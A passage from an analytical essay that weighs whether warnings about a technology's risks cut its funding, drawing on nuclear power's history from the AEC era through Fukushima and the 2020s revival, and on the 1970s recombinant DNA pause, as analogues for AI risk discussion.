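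Nobody could protect Weinberg in the same way, and he lost his post in 1973. In his memoir, *The First Nuclear Era* (1994), he recalled that Representative Chet Holifield, a powerful member of the Joint Committee, had told him that if he was worried about reactor safety, perhaps he should leave nuclear energy. Another reason was probably that Weinberg favored a molten salt reactor, which competed for money with Shaw's preferred breeder. The AEC canceled the molten salt program in the same year. Still, people at other laboratories could easily have concluded that it was dangerous to speak up.

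### What happened to the research money

The program lost no research money that anyone can trace to these warnings. If anything, the bad test results helped the AEC ask for more. In May 1971 George Kavanagh, an AEC official, asked the Joint Committee for extra safety funds and said that if the situation had been better, "we might not have been allowed to come up here asking for money."

Safety research had been short of money for another reason. In a series for the magazine *Science*, the reporter Robert Gillette found that the AEC had diverted or failed to spend $12 million of its safety research money between 1965 and 1968, or 8.5% of what Congress had provided. According to Gillette, Shaw's office had used money meant for the safety of ordinary reactors to develop the breeder. Research on breeder safety also took a large share of what remained. The cut therefore came from people promoting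 nuclear power, and Congress had not asked for it.

After the hearings, funding for safety research began to rise. Dixy Lee Ray, who became the AEC's chairman in 1973, took safety research away from Shaw's division, and Shaw resigned. Work on emergency cooling then expanded greatly. The breeder program didn't suffer either, at least at first. President Richard Nixon had made a working demonstration breeder a national goal in June 1971. In December 1973 Ray proposed that the government spend $10 billion on energy research over five years, with more than $4 billion of it for nuclear power. This was only a proposal, but it shows that a year and a half of damaging hearings hadn't led the AEC to ask for less.

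### Orders before Three Mile Island

Private investment followed a very different course. The counts in the table come from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. An order means that a utility or government agency ordered a reactor system, and a construction permit is the regulator's permission to start building.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders canceled | Construction permits |
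|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 1966 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| 1967 | 29 | 0 | 14 |
| 1968 | 16 | 0 | 23 |
| 1969 | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| 1970 | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | 4 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 8 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 14 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 |

Utilities ordered 80 reactors in 1972 and 1973, more than in any other two-year period. The emergency cooling hearings took place in those same years, and the AEC released the suppressed Brookhaven figures in 1973. This timing suggests that warnings did not directly frighten utilities out of ordering reactors.

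The market then collapsed, with utilities ordering 13 reactors and canceling 37 between 1975 and 1978. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate in *Three Mile Island* that 40% of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the 1979 accident. Similarly, the table shows that 53 of the 124 cancellations up to 2003, or 43%, had happened by the end of 1978.

New orders are stronger evidence that the decline began before Three Mile Island. They averaged 36 a year from 1972 to 1974 and a little over 3 a year from 1975 to 1978, then fell to zero, so about nine-tenths of the fall came before the accident. Cancellations lag because a utility that has already spent heavily on a reactor may keep going for years before canceling it. Koomey and Hultman (2011) point out in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, an earlier version of their analysis, that utilities eventually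 canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

### Why the orders stopped

Slower growth in demand for electricity is the best single explanation for the fall in orders. Demand grew by about 7% a year from 1960 until the early 1970s, and utilities planned for that to continue. After the oil shock of 1973, growth slowed to about 3%. A utility with a peak demand of 10,000 megawatts, planning ten years ahead, would need to supply about 19,700 megawatts at 7% growth but only about 13,400 at 3%, a difference equal to the output of about six large reactors.

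Utilities soon had far more capacity than they needed. They normally aim for capacity 15% to 20% above peak demand. According to Koomey and Hultman, the margin reached 27% in 1974 and 35% in 1975, and stayed at 30% or more through 1984.

Borrowing also became more expensive. The interest rate that banks charged their best customers reached 12% in mid-1974. High rates hurt reactors more than most projects because the owner must borrow for years before selling any electricity. Koomey and Hultman emphasize the 20% rates of about 1980, but those came too late to explain the fall in orders and fit the later cancellations better.

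The AEC's own report on the industry for 1974 blamed both of these causes. In a passage quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, the AEC wrote that utilities had deferred about half of all nuclear projects in the second half of 1974 because of "worsening financial conditions" and lower forecasts of demand. This is useful evidence because the AEC wanted faster licensing and would have had a motive to blame its critics instead. *What happened to the nuclear plant program in 1975*, an article in the trade magazine *Power Engineering*, described rapidly rising costs for both coal-fired and nuclear plants.

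The industry caused some of its own cost problems. In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build a 650-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price of $66 million. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* describes such deals as loss leaders, on which the company was prepared to lose a great deal of money to get the market going. Utilities then ordered much larger reactors before anyone had much experience of running the smaller ones. Builders started many of them with as little as 10% of the design complete, so they had to make expensive changes during construction. These overruns would have disappointed buyers even if nobody had mentioned safety.

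The timing also makes it harder to blame licensing for the fall in orders. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the AEC had to consider all of a reactor's environmental effects, including its discharge of warm water, and not just radiation. Schlesinger chose not to appeal. The ruling created a large backlog, and construction permits fell from 10 in 1970 to 4 in 1971. But the AEC issued 14 in 1973 and 23 in 1974, matching the previous record. Orders rose while the backlog was at its worst and collapsed after the AEC had begun to clear it.

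Organized opposition grew steadily, but its largest protests came too late to have caused the first collapse in reactor orders. California voters rejected strict limits on nuclear power by about two to one in June 1976. Police arrested more than 1,400 people who occupied the site of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire in 1977. By then utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors.

### Did the critics cost the industry money?

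Opposition did cost the industry money. Environmental groups pushed utilities into installing cooling ponds and towers worth millions of dollars, and every month's delay in starting a finished reactor cost its owner millions more. If a utility has borrowed $500 million at 10% interest, a one-year delay at the end of construction adds $50 million in interest. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* holds that protests made it difficult for the industry to reach its goals. A utility executive in 1974 might also have expected more court cases and more cooling rules. That fear could have discouraged orders even while permits were recovering, and the annual counts wouldn't show it.

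The funding argument looks stronger here than it did for tobacco, but it applies only partly to warnings about accidents, because the Calvert Cliffs ruling was mostly about other environmental effects. Utilities would also have had a reason to put up with the delays if they had needed the electricity. With demand growing at 3% and spare capacity already well above the usual margin, they had little reason to. The critics probably made a bad market worse and may have made it harder for orders to recover, but the slump in demand would have stopped most of the new orders without them.

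People who favor openness say secrecy did the greater damage. The AEC's private memos became public in 1972 and the Brookhaven update in 1973. In October 1974 President Gerald Ford signed a law that abolished the agency and split promotion from regulation. Critics of its dual role had wanted that for years, although the energy crisis was also a reason for the reorganization. Distrust kept spreading after 1974. Koomey and Hultman count the industry's loss of credibility among the main causes of its decline, and they mention a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama and three former General Electric engineers who joined the opposition.

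Secrecy clearly hurt the AEC, but there is less evidence from reactor orders that it hurt sales. Utilities ordered record numbers of reactors while the embarrassing documents were coming out. Their managers cared about price and demand, and public distrust would have affected them mainly through later rules and court cases.

Openness might also have saved the industry money by prompting changes to emergency cooling systems while they were still being designed, when changes were fairly cheap. The AEC's outside safety experts had urged realistic tests of these systems for years, but the agency had barely begun them when utilities were committing tens of billions of dollars to reactors that relied on emergency cooling. By the time of the hearings, many of the systems had already been built, and the AEC had to choose between requiring expensive changes and writing rules that existing reactors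 could meet.

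## Nuclear power since 1979: accidents, costs and the return of support

American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by March 1979, but France, Japan and the Soviet Union were still building them quickly. The following decades therefore provide good evidence of how much a serious accident harms an industry. They also help with the harder question of whether public fear damaged nuclear power more than the accidents themselves did.

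### Three accidents and the warnings before them

On March 28, 1979, the pumps supplying cooling water failed at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, letting water escape. The operators misread their instruments, concluded that the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Three Mile Island Accident* attributes the accident to a combination of equipment malfunctions, design problems and worker errors. The radioactive releases were small and had no detectable effect on anyone's health, according to the commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

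A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, and the operators there made the same mistake. Their reactor was running at low power and wasn't damaged. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at the company that supplied both reactors, urged his colleagues to warn the company's customers. They hadn't done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident 13 months later.

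On April 26, 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were running a test with the reactor in an unstable state. Its design made the power rise as cooling water turned to steam, and its control rods briefly sped up the reaction when they first entered the core. Explosions destroyed the building, and a fire spread radioactive material across Europe for about nine days. Soviet officials waited 36 hours before telling local residents, according to *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024). Soviet engineers had noticed the control-rod problem at a plant in Lithuania in 1983 but hadn't fixed it, and the operators at Chernobyl didn't know how dangerous it was.

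At Chernobyl, 134 plant staff and emergency workers developed acute radiation syndrome, and the radiation killed 28 of them, according to a background paper from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), part of the United Nations system. Among the general public, the only health effect that UN scientists could attribute to radiation was an increase in thyroid cancer, according to the UN Information Service. Up to several thousand of the most exposed people could eventually die of cancer caused by the radiation, according to an expert projection published by the IAEA, but the projection is highly uncertain.

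On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and cut the power to its cooling systems, and three reactor cores melted. Engineers at the plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could exceed 15 meters, far above the plant's defenses. Managers asked for further study instead of raising them. In October 2012 a reform task force inside TEPCO admitted that the company had avoided stronger precautions partly because it feared they would alarm people living nearby and encourage lawsuits and antinuclear campaigns. The argument that talking about AI risk harms funding rests on the same reasoning. By the time of the admission, the Japanese government had taken control of TEPCO to keep it from collapsing.

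So before each accident, somebody in the industry knew about the weakness involved. That supports the assumption in the break-even calculation that open discussion can make accidents less likely. But hindsight exaggerates the value of these warnings, because engineers also write many memos about faults that never cause an accident. And Dunn wanted his company to write to its customers, which is a much smaller step than telling the public that reactors are dangerous.

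### New rules and abandoned plans

After Three Mile Island, the NRC issued no operating licenses for almost a year. *The Three Mile Island Unit 2 accident and its impact on the NRC* lists operator training, control room design, utility management, emergency planning and the choice of sites among the areas affected. Some of the changes were cheap, but others were very expensive because utilities had to rebuild parts of nearly complete plants.

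The emergency planning rules also gave local governments a way to block a reactor. In 1983 Suffolk County, New York, declared that people near the new Shoreham plant could not evacuate safely, and refused to take part in any emergency plan. The utility finished the plant at a cost of more than $5 billion but, almost entirely because of public fear, never ran it commercially and eventually gave it to the state for $1.

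*The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that more than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, but nearly two-thirds opposed expansion by 1984.

Chernobyl changed policy mainly outside the United States. Soviet engineers modified the remaining reactors of the same type, and governments agreed to notify one another of accidents. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and according to Russell, Italy abandoned it in 1990.

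After Fukushima, Japan took its reactors offline one after another. Only 17 of 54 were running in mid-May 2011, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear generation rise in 2010*, and a year later none were. Japan's new regulator then set much stricter rules for restarting them. Germany shut eight reactors at once, nearly half its fleet, according to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. Its last three reactors ran until April 2023, although CNAS writes that Germany closed all 17. China paused approvals of new reactors for more than a year.

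### Russell's figure

Russell correctly wrote in 2019 that net new capacity per year from 1991 to 2010 was about a tenth of what it was immediately before Chernobyl. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2011), world capacity rose from 168.3 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 1982 to 245.8 GW at the end of 1985, or 25.8 GW a year. (A large reactor produces about 1 GW.) Between the end of 1990 and the end of 2010, it rose from 318.3 GW to 375.3 GW, or 2.9 GW a year, which is 11% of the earlier rate. The figure is 13% if the earlier rate is measured over the five years before Chernobyl, and 10% if it is measured over two.

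However, the reactors that opened just before Chernobyl resulted from much earlier decisions. Half of those connected to the grid from 1981 to 1985 had taken more than eight years to build. Construction starts are therefore a better guide to what governments and utilities wanted at the time. The averages below come from the same IAEA data.

| Years | Reactors started per year | GW started per year | Timing |
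|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–76 | 39 | 37.4 | Peak |
| 1977–78 | 24 | 22.2 | Before Three Mile Island |
| 1979–82 | 21 | 19.5 | After Three Mile Island |
| 1983–85 | 15 | 12.7 | Before Chernobyl |
| 1986–90 | 8 | 6.7 | After Chernobyl |
| 1991–2000 | 3 | 2.7 | |
| 2001–07 | 4 | 2.7 | |
| 2008–10 | 13 | 13.2 | Before Fukushima, mostly in China |

Annual reactor construction starts fell by 34.7 GW between the mid-1970s and the 1990s. About 44% of that fall came before Three Mile Island and 71% came before Chernobyl, so Chernobyl can't explain most of the slowdown. The accidents may still explain much of the later fall, and why construction didn't recover when the economy did.

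In 1986 two IAEA staff members, L. L. Bennett and R. Skjoeldebrand, made the same point about timing in an article that the IAEA Bulletin (2009) reprinted. They attributed the rapid growth of the time to orders from the 1970s and expected about 370 GW of nuclear capacity by 1990 unless there were cancellations or slowdowns. The world had 318 GW in 1990 and didn't pass 370 GW until 2007. Chernobyl probably accounts for some of that shortfall, but slow construction does too.

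Statistical studies give the accidents a larger role, though they disagree about Three Mile Island. *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy* (Csereklyei 2014) used annual construction starts in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 and found that Chernobyl reduced starts worldwide but Three Mile Island did not. A working-paper version also found that the Chernobyl effect wore off in some regions. *Splitting Atoms* (Fuhrmann 2012) studied 129 countries from 1965 to 2000 and concluded that major accidents made reactor construction much less likely, especially in democracies and in countries new to nuclear power.

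CNAS cites much larger figures: a 72% decline in global reactor construction associated with Three Mile Island, and countries more than 90% less likely to build reactors after Chernobyl. The first figure is hard to reconcile with Csereklyei's result. Construction starts had already fallen from 42 in 1976 to 23 in 1978, and a simple before-and-after comparison would include part of that earlier decline in the accident's effect.

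If Chernobyl caused the whole drop in starts from 12.7 GW a year to 2.7 GW, the share *c* of later funding lost to an accident would be 78%. This is best treated as an upper limit, since starts were falling anyway.

### The case against the regulators

Bernard Cohen, a physicist at the University of Pittsburgh, blamed public fear for the rising cost of nuclear plants. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) he argued that journalists and activists had given the public a wildly exaggerated idea of radiation's dangers. Regulators responded by repeatedly adding requirements, which he called ratcheting. He estimated that this had roughly quadrupled the cost of a plant, apart from inflation, between the early 1970s and the early 1980s. Over the 1970s, the steel needed for a plant of the same output rose by 41% and the concrete by 27%, and the time needed to build one rose from about 7 years to 12.

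This is the most serious version of the funding argument in the nuclear case, because the warnings would have done harm by raising costs.

FEE, a free-market advocacy group, also argues that the main impact of Three Mile Island was psychological. In a preliminary paper, Makarin and colleagues find that American politicians who received money from fossil fuel companies became more likely to vote against nuclear power after Chernobyl. Newspapers with more fossil fuel advertising also published more antinuclear articles. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by mining unions gave more antinuclear speeches but did not speak more about other public safety questions. The paper suggests that an industry's competitors can use an accident against it, but it can't show how many reactors these campaigns stopped.

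Four studies of construction costs help to test Cohen's account.

Charles Komanoff, an energy economist and critic of nuclear power, published *Power Plant Cost Escalation* in 1981. He compared 46 American reactors completed between 1971 and 1978 with 116 coal plants, using regressions to separate the effects of size, location and other features. After inflation, the cost of a kilowatt of nuclear capacity rose by 142% in those seven years, compared with 68% for coal. Komanoff agreed with Cohen that safety rules were driving up costs, but he thought the rules were reasonable because each reactor had to become safer to keep the total risk constant as the number of reactors grew, and because operating them kept revealing new faults. Every reactor in his sample was finished before Three Mile Island, so the accident can't have started the rise.

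Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman (2007) calculated the full cost of electricity from 99 American reactors, including construction, fuel, operation and a 6% return on capital. Costs ranged from about 3 to 14 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2004 dollars, with a small group of very expensive plants at the top. Some of the spread reflects stricter rules for later plants, but since the same federal regulator oversaw them all, it also suggests that the skill of the owner and builder mattered a lot.

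Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, more than half of all those ever built. They used overnight cost, which excludes interest during construction. American reactors unfinished at the time of the Three Mile Island accident had a median cost nearly three times that of earlier ones. But costs rose much more slowly in France, and in South Korea they fell by about half between the first reactors and the most recent. Lovering and her colleagues concluded that rising costs are not inherent to nuclear power.

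Koomey, Hultman and Arnulf Grubler objected in 2017 that overnight cost leaves out interest during construction, one of the main penalties of building slowly. Suppose a plant has an overnight cost of $3 billion, spent evenly over construction and borrowed at 10%. It would cost about $4.0 billion by the time it opened if it took 6 years to build, and about $5.6 billion if it took 12. The three also pointed out that the South Korean figures came from the country's own nuclear company and that nobody had audited them independently. These objections weaken the South Korean result more than the American one, since adding interest would make the slow American plants even more expensive.

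Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) used detailed cost accounts and engineering models to study the causes of the American cost increase. More than half of the rise from 1976 to 1987 came from what they called soft factors, such as the cost of supervising workers, rather than from the standardized reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. At recent plants, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

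Regulation probably explains more of the increase than its defenders tend to admit, because some of that supervision existed to satisfy inspectors. But Cohen's claim that it explains nearly all of the increase is hard to reconcile with the two newest American reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia. The NRC approved their design and licensed them before full construction began, under a process meant to prevent the changes Cohen complained about. EBSCO's *Nuclear power plants* records $8.3 billion in federal loan guarantees for the project. According to Makarin and colleagues, the project's estimated cost still rose from $14 billion to $23 billion, and the final bill was well over $30 billion. The builders had started with incomplete designs and an inexperienced workforce, much as their predecessors had in the 1960s.

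The yearly cost of regulation is also fairly modest. Makarin and colleagues cite an estimate of around $60 million for an average American plant, or about 0.8 cents per kilowatt-hour for a 1 GW reactor running 90% of the time. Delays and redesign during construction can cost far more.

### Four countries with the same news

France, South Korea, Germany and the United States all followed the news of the accidents in Pennsylvania and at Chernobyl but responded very differently, which suggests that warnings and accidents alone were not enough to stop nuclear power. The IAEA figures below show capacity in GW and the median time, in months, to build the reactors that opened in each period.

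| Country | Capacity 1980 | 1990 | 2010 | Build time, opened 1976–80 | Build time, opened 1986–90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 14.4 | 55.8 | 63.1 | 66 | 86 |
| South Korea | 0.6 | 7.2 | 18.7 | 63 | 62 |
| Germany | 10.3 | 21.3 | 20.5 | 68 | 103 |
| United States | 50.9 | 96.2 | 101.2 | 100 | 146 |

France had little coal or oil. After the oil shock of 1973, its government launched a huge nuclear program through a single state-owned utility, which built a few standard designs many times. Bennett and Skjoeldebrand report that imports fell from 84% of France's energy supply in 1974 to 64% in 1985. Protesters had few legal means of delaying a plant. France slowed construction in the 1990s largely because it had enough reactors, which by 2010 produced 74% of its electricity. A new reactor begun at Flamanville in 2007 took 17 years to build and cost about four times its original budget.

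South Korea also depended on imported fuel and had a state utility, and it had an authoritarian government until 1987. It kept building similar reactors, and its construction times hardly changed. But in 2012 and 2013 investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of parts, and the government had to shut several reactors to replace the parts.

Germany had plenty of coal and a strong antinuclear movement, whose supporters helped put the Green Party in parliament in 1983. After Chernobyl, the Social Democrats, one of the two largest parties, also decided to abandon nuclear power. Germany opened its last new reactors in 1989.

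American nuclear capacity doubled between 1980 and 2010 because utilities finished reactors they had ordered before 1974. In the late 1970s, American builders were already taking more than eight years to finish a reactor, compared with about five and a half in the other three countries. Dozens of private utilities were building different designs, and critics could challenge each plant separately.

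Fuhrmann's finding that accidents have more effect in democracies fits South Korea but not France, which was a democracy. A country's need for energy and how it organized construction seem to have mattered at least as much as what the public heard. For the funding argument, this means frightening news does the most damage where buyers have a cheap alternative and opponents can cause expensive delays.

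### The cost of leaving

Excessive fear can also kill people. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha studied Germany's decision to close its reactors after Fukushima. They used hourly power plant data and a machine learning model to estimate how each plant would have run without the closures. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear electricity. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year, mostly from roughly 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. In the version published in 2022, which Makarin and colleagues cite, the estimate fell to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year.

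The range is wide because the result depends heavily on assumptions about pollution and the value of avoiding a death. It also covers only the first years, when Germany had less wind and solar power than it has now. Still, if 1,100 deaths a year is roughly right, the closures would have caused several thousand deaths within a few years, comparable to the number projected among the people most exposed at Chernobyl.

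Makarin and colleagues go much further and estimate that the slowdown after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide. They warn against taking that number literally. The estimate also depends on how many reactors people would otherwise have built. Construction starts were already declining before 1986, which suggests that there would have been fewer reactors than the earlier boom implied.

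These deaths are a strong reason to describe risks accurately but not much reason to stay silent about them, since German voters were reacting to a real accident at a plant whose operator had kept quiet about its tsunami estimate.

### An industry that inspected itself

American nuclear companies responded to Three Mile Island partly by talking about their failures, at least to one another. A presidential commission recommended that the industry develop its own standards of excellence. Companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months of the accident, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, published by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association.

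*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that the companies had realized they were "hostages of each other", a phrase it takes from the political scientist Joseph Rees. A badly run plant in one state could ruin a careful operator's business in another. INPO sends teams to inspect plants, grades them and circulates reports of mistakes so that others can avoid them. It relies mostly on peer pressure among executives, but a company must also belong to INPO to buy cover from the industry's mutual insurer, which uses the inspections to set premiums. In one case INPO forced out a utility's two top executives by passing damaging information to the NRC.

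Trout notes that from 1975 the law required reactor owners to share the cost of a very large accident. Yet they created no such body until an accident had happened. This suggests that firms find it hard to act on a shared risk to their reputation while it is hypothetical.

American plants improved a great deal afterwards. They produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 91% in 2010, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. This improvement does not prove that INPO was effective, though the trade association treats it as proof. The NRC also tightened its rules over the same period, and Makarin and colleagues cite research finding that plants became more efficient after states deregulated their electricity markets in the late 1990s. There is no similar group of American reactors that operated without INPO to compare against. Trout considers INPO an unusually effective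 case of self-regulation, but thinks it works because the government can still revoke a license.

INPO's candor is also limited, because it keeps its plant evaluations confidential. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing evidence about both companies began to come out in court, and other nuclear companies pressed them to settle. The desire to protect a shared reputation made the industry more honest internally but, at least in that case, less honest with outsiders. That desire didn't bring back new orders, though it probably helped existing plants stay open long enough to benefit from a change in the market.

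### The return of support

Support for nuclear power returned in the 2020s. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made imported gas expensive and unreliable, and governments wanted low-carbon electricity. In Gallup's polls, American support rose from 44% in 2016 to 61% in 2025. Belgium's parliament repealed the country's 2003 nuclear phase-out law in May 2025. The same year, the Swiss government proposed lifting its ban on new plants, and the Italian government began preparing a law to allow them again. Germany has not reopened its reactors.

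AI companies became some of the most eager new customers. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of electricity from Three Mile Island's undamaged Unit 1, which had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Guerra and Khlaaf, two safety specialists writing for the AI Now Institute, cite a forecast that AI will increase data centers' demand for power by 160% by 2030. They also report that AI companies hope to get 5 to 50 GW from nuclear plants by 2028.

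Cohen's view of regulation became official policy in the United States. On May 23, 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a reform of the NRC, complaining that it had tried to protect Americans from the most remote risks without regard for the cost. He set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors, told the NRC to reconsider its assumption that even very small doses of radiation do some harm, and gave it until November 2026 to finish rewriting its rules. He also set a goal of 400 GW of American nuclear capacity by 2050, about four times the 2024 level.

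Guerra and Khlaaf object that the order makes the regulator less independent and discards safety principles without a tested replacement. They warn that an accident under looser rules could cause lasting public distrust of nuclear power. Supporters of the order can reply that the present rules also cause harm, including pollution from coal and gas plants.

The revival counts against a strong form of the funding argument. People have talked about Chernobyl and Fukushima for years, but investors came back once they needed the electricity. Most of this money, however, is going to existing reactors or to plans for new ones. Guerra and Khlaaf say a nuclear plant usually takes 10 to 20 years to develop, far longer than AI companies want to wait.

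## Gene splicing, modified crops and nanotechnology: what happened when researchers raised the risks

Advocates picked tobacco, nuclear power and climate change because each supports something they already believe about AI, so these cases are a biased sample. Technologies whose own researchers raised the alarm are a fairer test. In 1974, molecular biologists asked one another to stop experiments that their own grants and careers depended on, much as AI researchers depend on the field they criticize. Nanotechnology also had an early enthusiast who publicized its dangers. Genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe are a useful contrast, because their makers mostly offered reassurance while the warnings came from other people.

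### The pause on gene splicing

Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting pieces of DNA out of different organisms and joining them. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. He might then have put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a microbiologist named Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed that part of the experiment. Donald Fredrickson later ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research, so he had an inside view of the dispute and a stake in it.

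Scientists were worrying about money before the public had heard of the risks. In January 1973 about 100 of them discussed dangerous viruses at Asilomar, a conference center in California. Many feared that research budgets wouldn't cover the cost of safer laboratories. Francis Black of Yale said the cost would reduce the number of grants, and that five or ten deaths might be worth accepting to control cancer. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, objected that the people who died might have nothing to do with the research. He wanted the National Cancer Institute either to pay for safety or to declare the viruses harmless. The funding argument at this point was about the cost of precautions, and nobody had yet suggested that frightened politicians would cut the budget.

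Later that year Herbert Boyer told a scientific meeting about an enzyme that made gene splicing much easier. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy put Berg in charge. His committee, which included Watson and the virologist David Baltimore, had no evidence that anyone had been hurt, but in July 1974 it asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiments. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

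About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide what to do next, with 16 journalists watching. They voted to resume most of the work with physical safeguards, such as sealed laboratories, and biological ones, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including Watson, who had called for an end to the pause two days earlier. An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the vote.

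NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. They prohibited a few experiments and assigned the others to laboratories at four levels of containment. At first the guidelines applied only to scientists with NIH funding, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies chose to comply, according to the congressional briefing *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982).

### Cambridge and Congress

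The warning soon had political effects, as the funding argument predicts. *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that politicians and activists exploited an issue that molecular biologists were already handling sensibly. It mentions Senate hearings under Edward Kennedy in April 1975 and hearings by legislators in four states.

The best-known fight was in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory at the second-highest level of containment. In July 1976 Mayor Alfred Vellucci persuaded the city council to halt research of this kind at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The city appointed a panel of residents, who spent months listening to both sides and recommended letting the research proceed with a few extra precautions. The council agreed in February 1977.

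Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Fredrickson's staff drafted the mildest, mainly to stop cities from making their own rules. Others would have required scientists to get licenses, or banned the research until someone had assessed the risks. Two major bills cleared their committees, but neither reached the floor of the House or Senate. Fredrickson estimated that the controversy took up a third to a half of his working hours between 1976 and 1978.

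Some researchers lost time too. In early 1977 a team in San Francisco discovered that it had cloned the rat insulin gene with a bacterial carrier that NIH had not fully approved, and had to repeat the work. Stephen Hall's *Invisible Frontiers* (1987) describes how a Harvard group trying to clone the human insulin gene in 1978 had to use a British military laboratory because the American rules required the highest containment. The group's samples were contaminated with rat DNA. The new company Genentech and its academic partners succeeded first, having avoided the strictest rules by building the gene chemically instead of taking it from human tissue.

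The rules didn't stay strict for long. By 1978 NIH had concluded that they were tighter than necessary, and a looser version took effect at the start of 1979. NIH loosened them again in January and November 1980. In July 1981 it exempted most experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, the strain used in about 80% of studies. Fredrickson had insisted on guidelines because NIH could revise them more easily than Congress could revise a law, and choosing guidelines was probably his most valuable decision for the field.

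Several of the scientists who gave the warning later thought it had gone too far. Watson published an essay in 1978 called "Trying to Bury Asilomar" and dismissed the original fears as "mysticism", according to *Private knowledge and public policy* (1993), an unpublished research proposal. Baltimore didn't disown the pause, but in 1981 he and a colleague proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The NIH committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH money. Berg kept defending Asilomar and wrote in 2008 that it had won the public's trust.

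It's hard to say who was right. None of the feared epidemics happened, which fits Watson's view that there had been little to fear. But in 1974 nobody had the evidence to know that, and some of the experiments that could have settled the question looked dangerous themselves.

### What happened to the money for gene splicing

Federal money for the research grew quickly after the controversy. The Office of Technology Assessment (1984), in *Government Funding of Basic and Applied Research*, printed these NIH figures for projects involving "genetic manipulation".

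| Fiscal year | Projects | Awards ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 546 | 61 |
| 1979 | 847 | 103 |
| 1980 | 1,061 | 131 |
| 1981 | 1,400 | 164 |
| 1982 | 1,588 | 185 |

The total awarded tripled in four years, or roughly doubled after inflation. The average award barely changed, at a little over $110,000, so the growth came from new projects. But NIH staff sorted the projects by keyword, and some involved no recombinant DNA.

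The series also starts too late for a proper comparison of funding before and after the warning. The National Science Foundation has earlier figures. It spent about $35 million on grants with some recombinant DNA component between fiscal years 1975 and 1980, or roughly $6 million a year, and $12.8 million in 1982 alone. Its fiscal year 1975 began in the month of the Berg letter. Very little money had gone to the technique before the letter, because Boyer and his collaborators had only developed it in 1973. Unlike AI, the field therefore had little funding to lose when its researchers issued their warning.

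Federal spending on basic research fell by about 15% after inflation between 1968 and 1976, so gene splicing was attracting money while many other fields were struggling.

Gene splicing might have attracted even more funding without the warning. *Private knowledge and public policy* claims that both NIH and companies increased their funding because the guidelines became looser in the early 1980s. If so, the earlier guidelines had been limiting funding. The NIH figures partly support this, since the largest percentage increase, 69%, came in fiscal 1979, when the first looser rules took effect. The same document suggests that the drama of Asilomar attracted venture capitalists to the field. That is only a guess in a book outline, but talk of danger can make a technology sound powerful.

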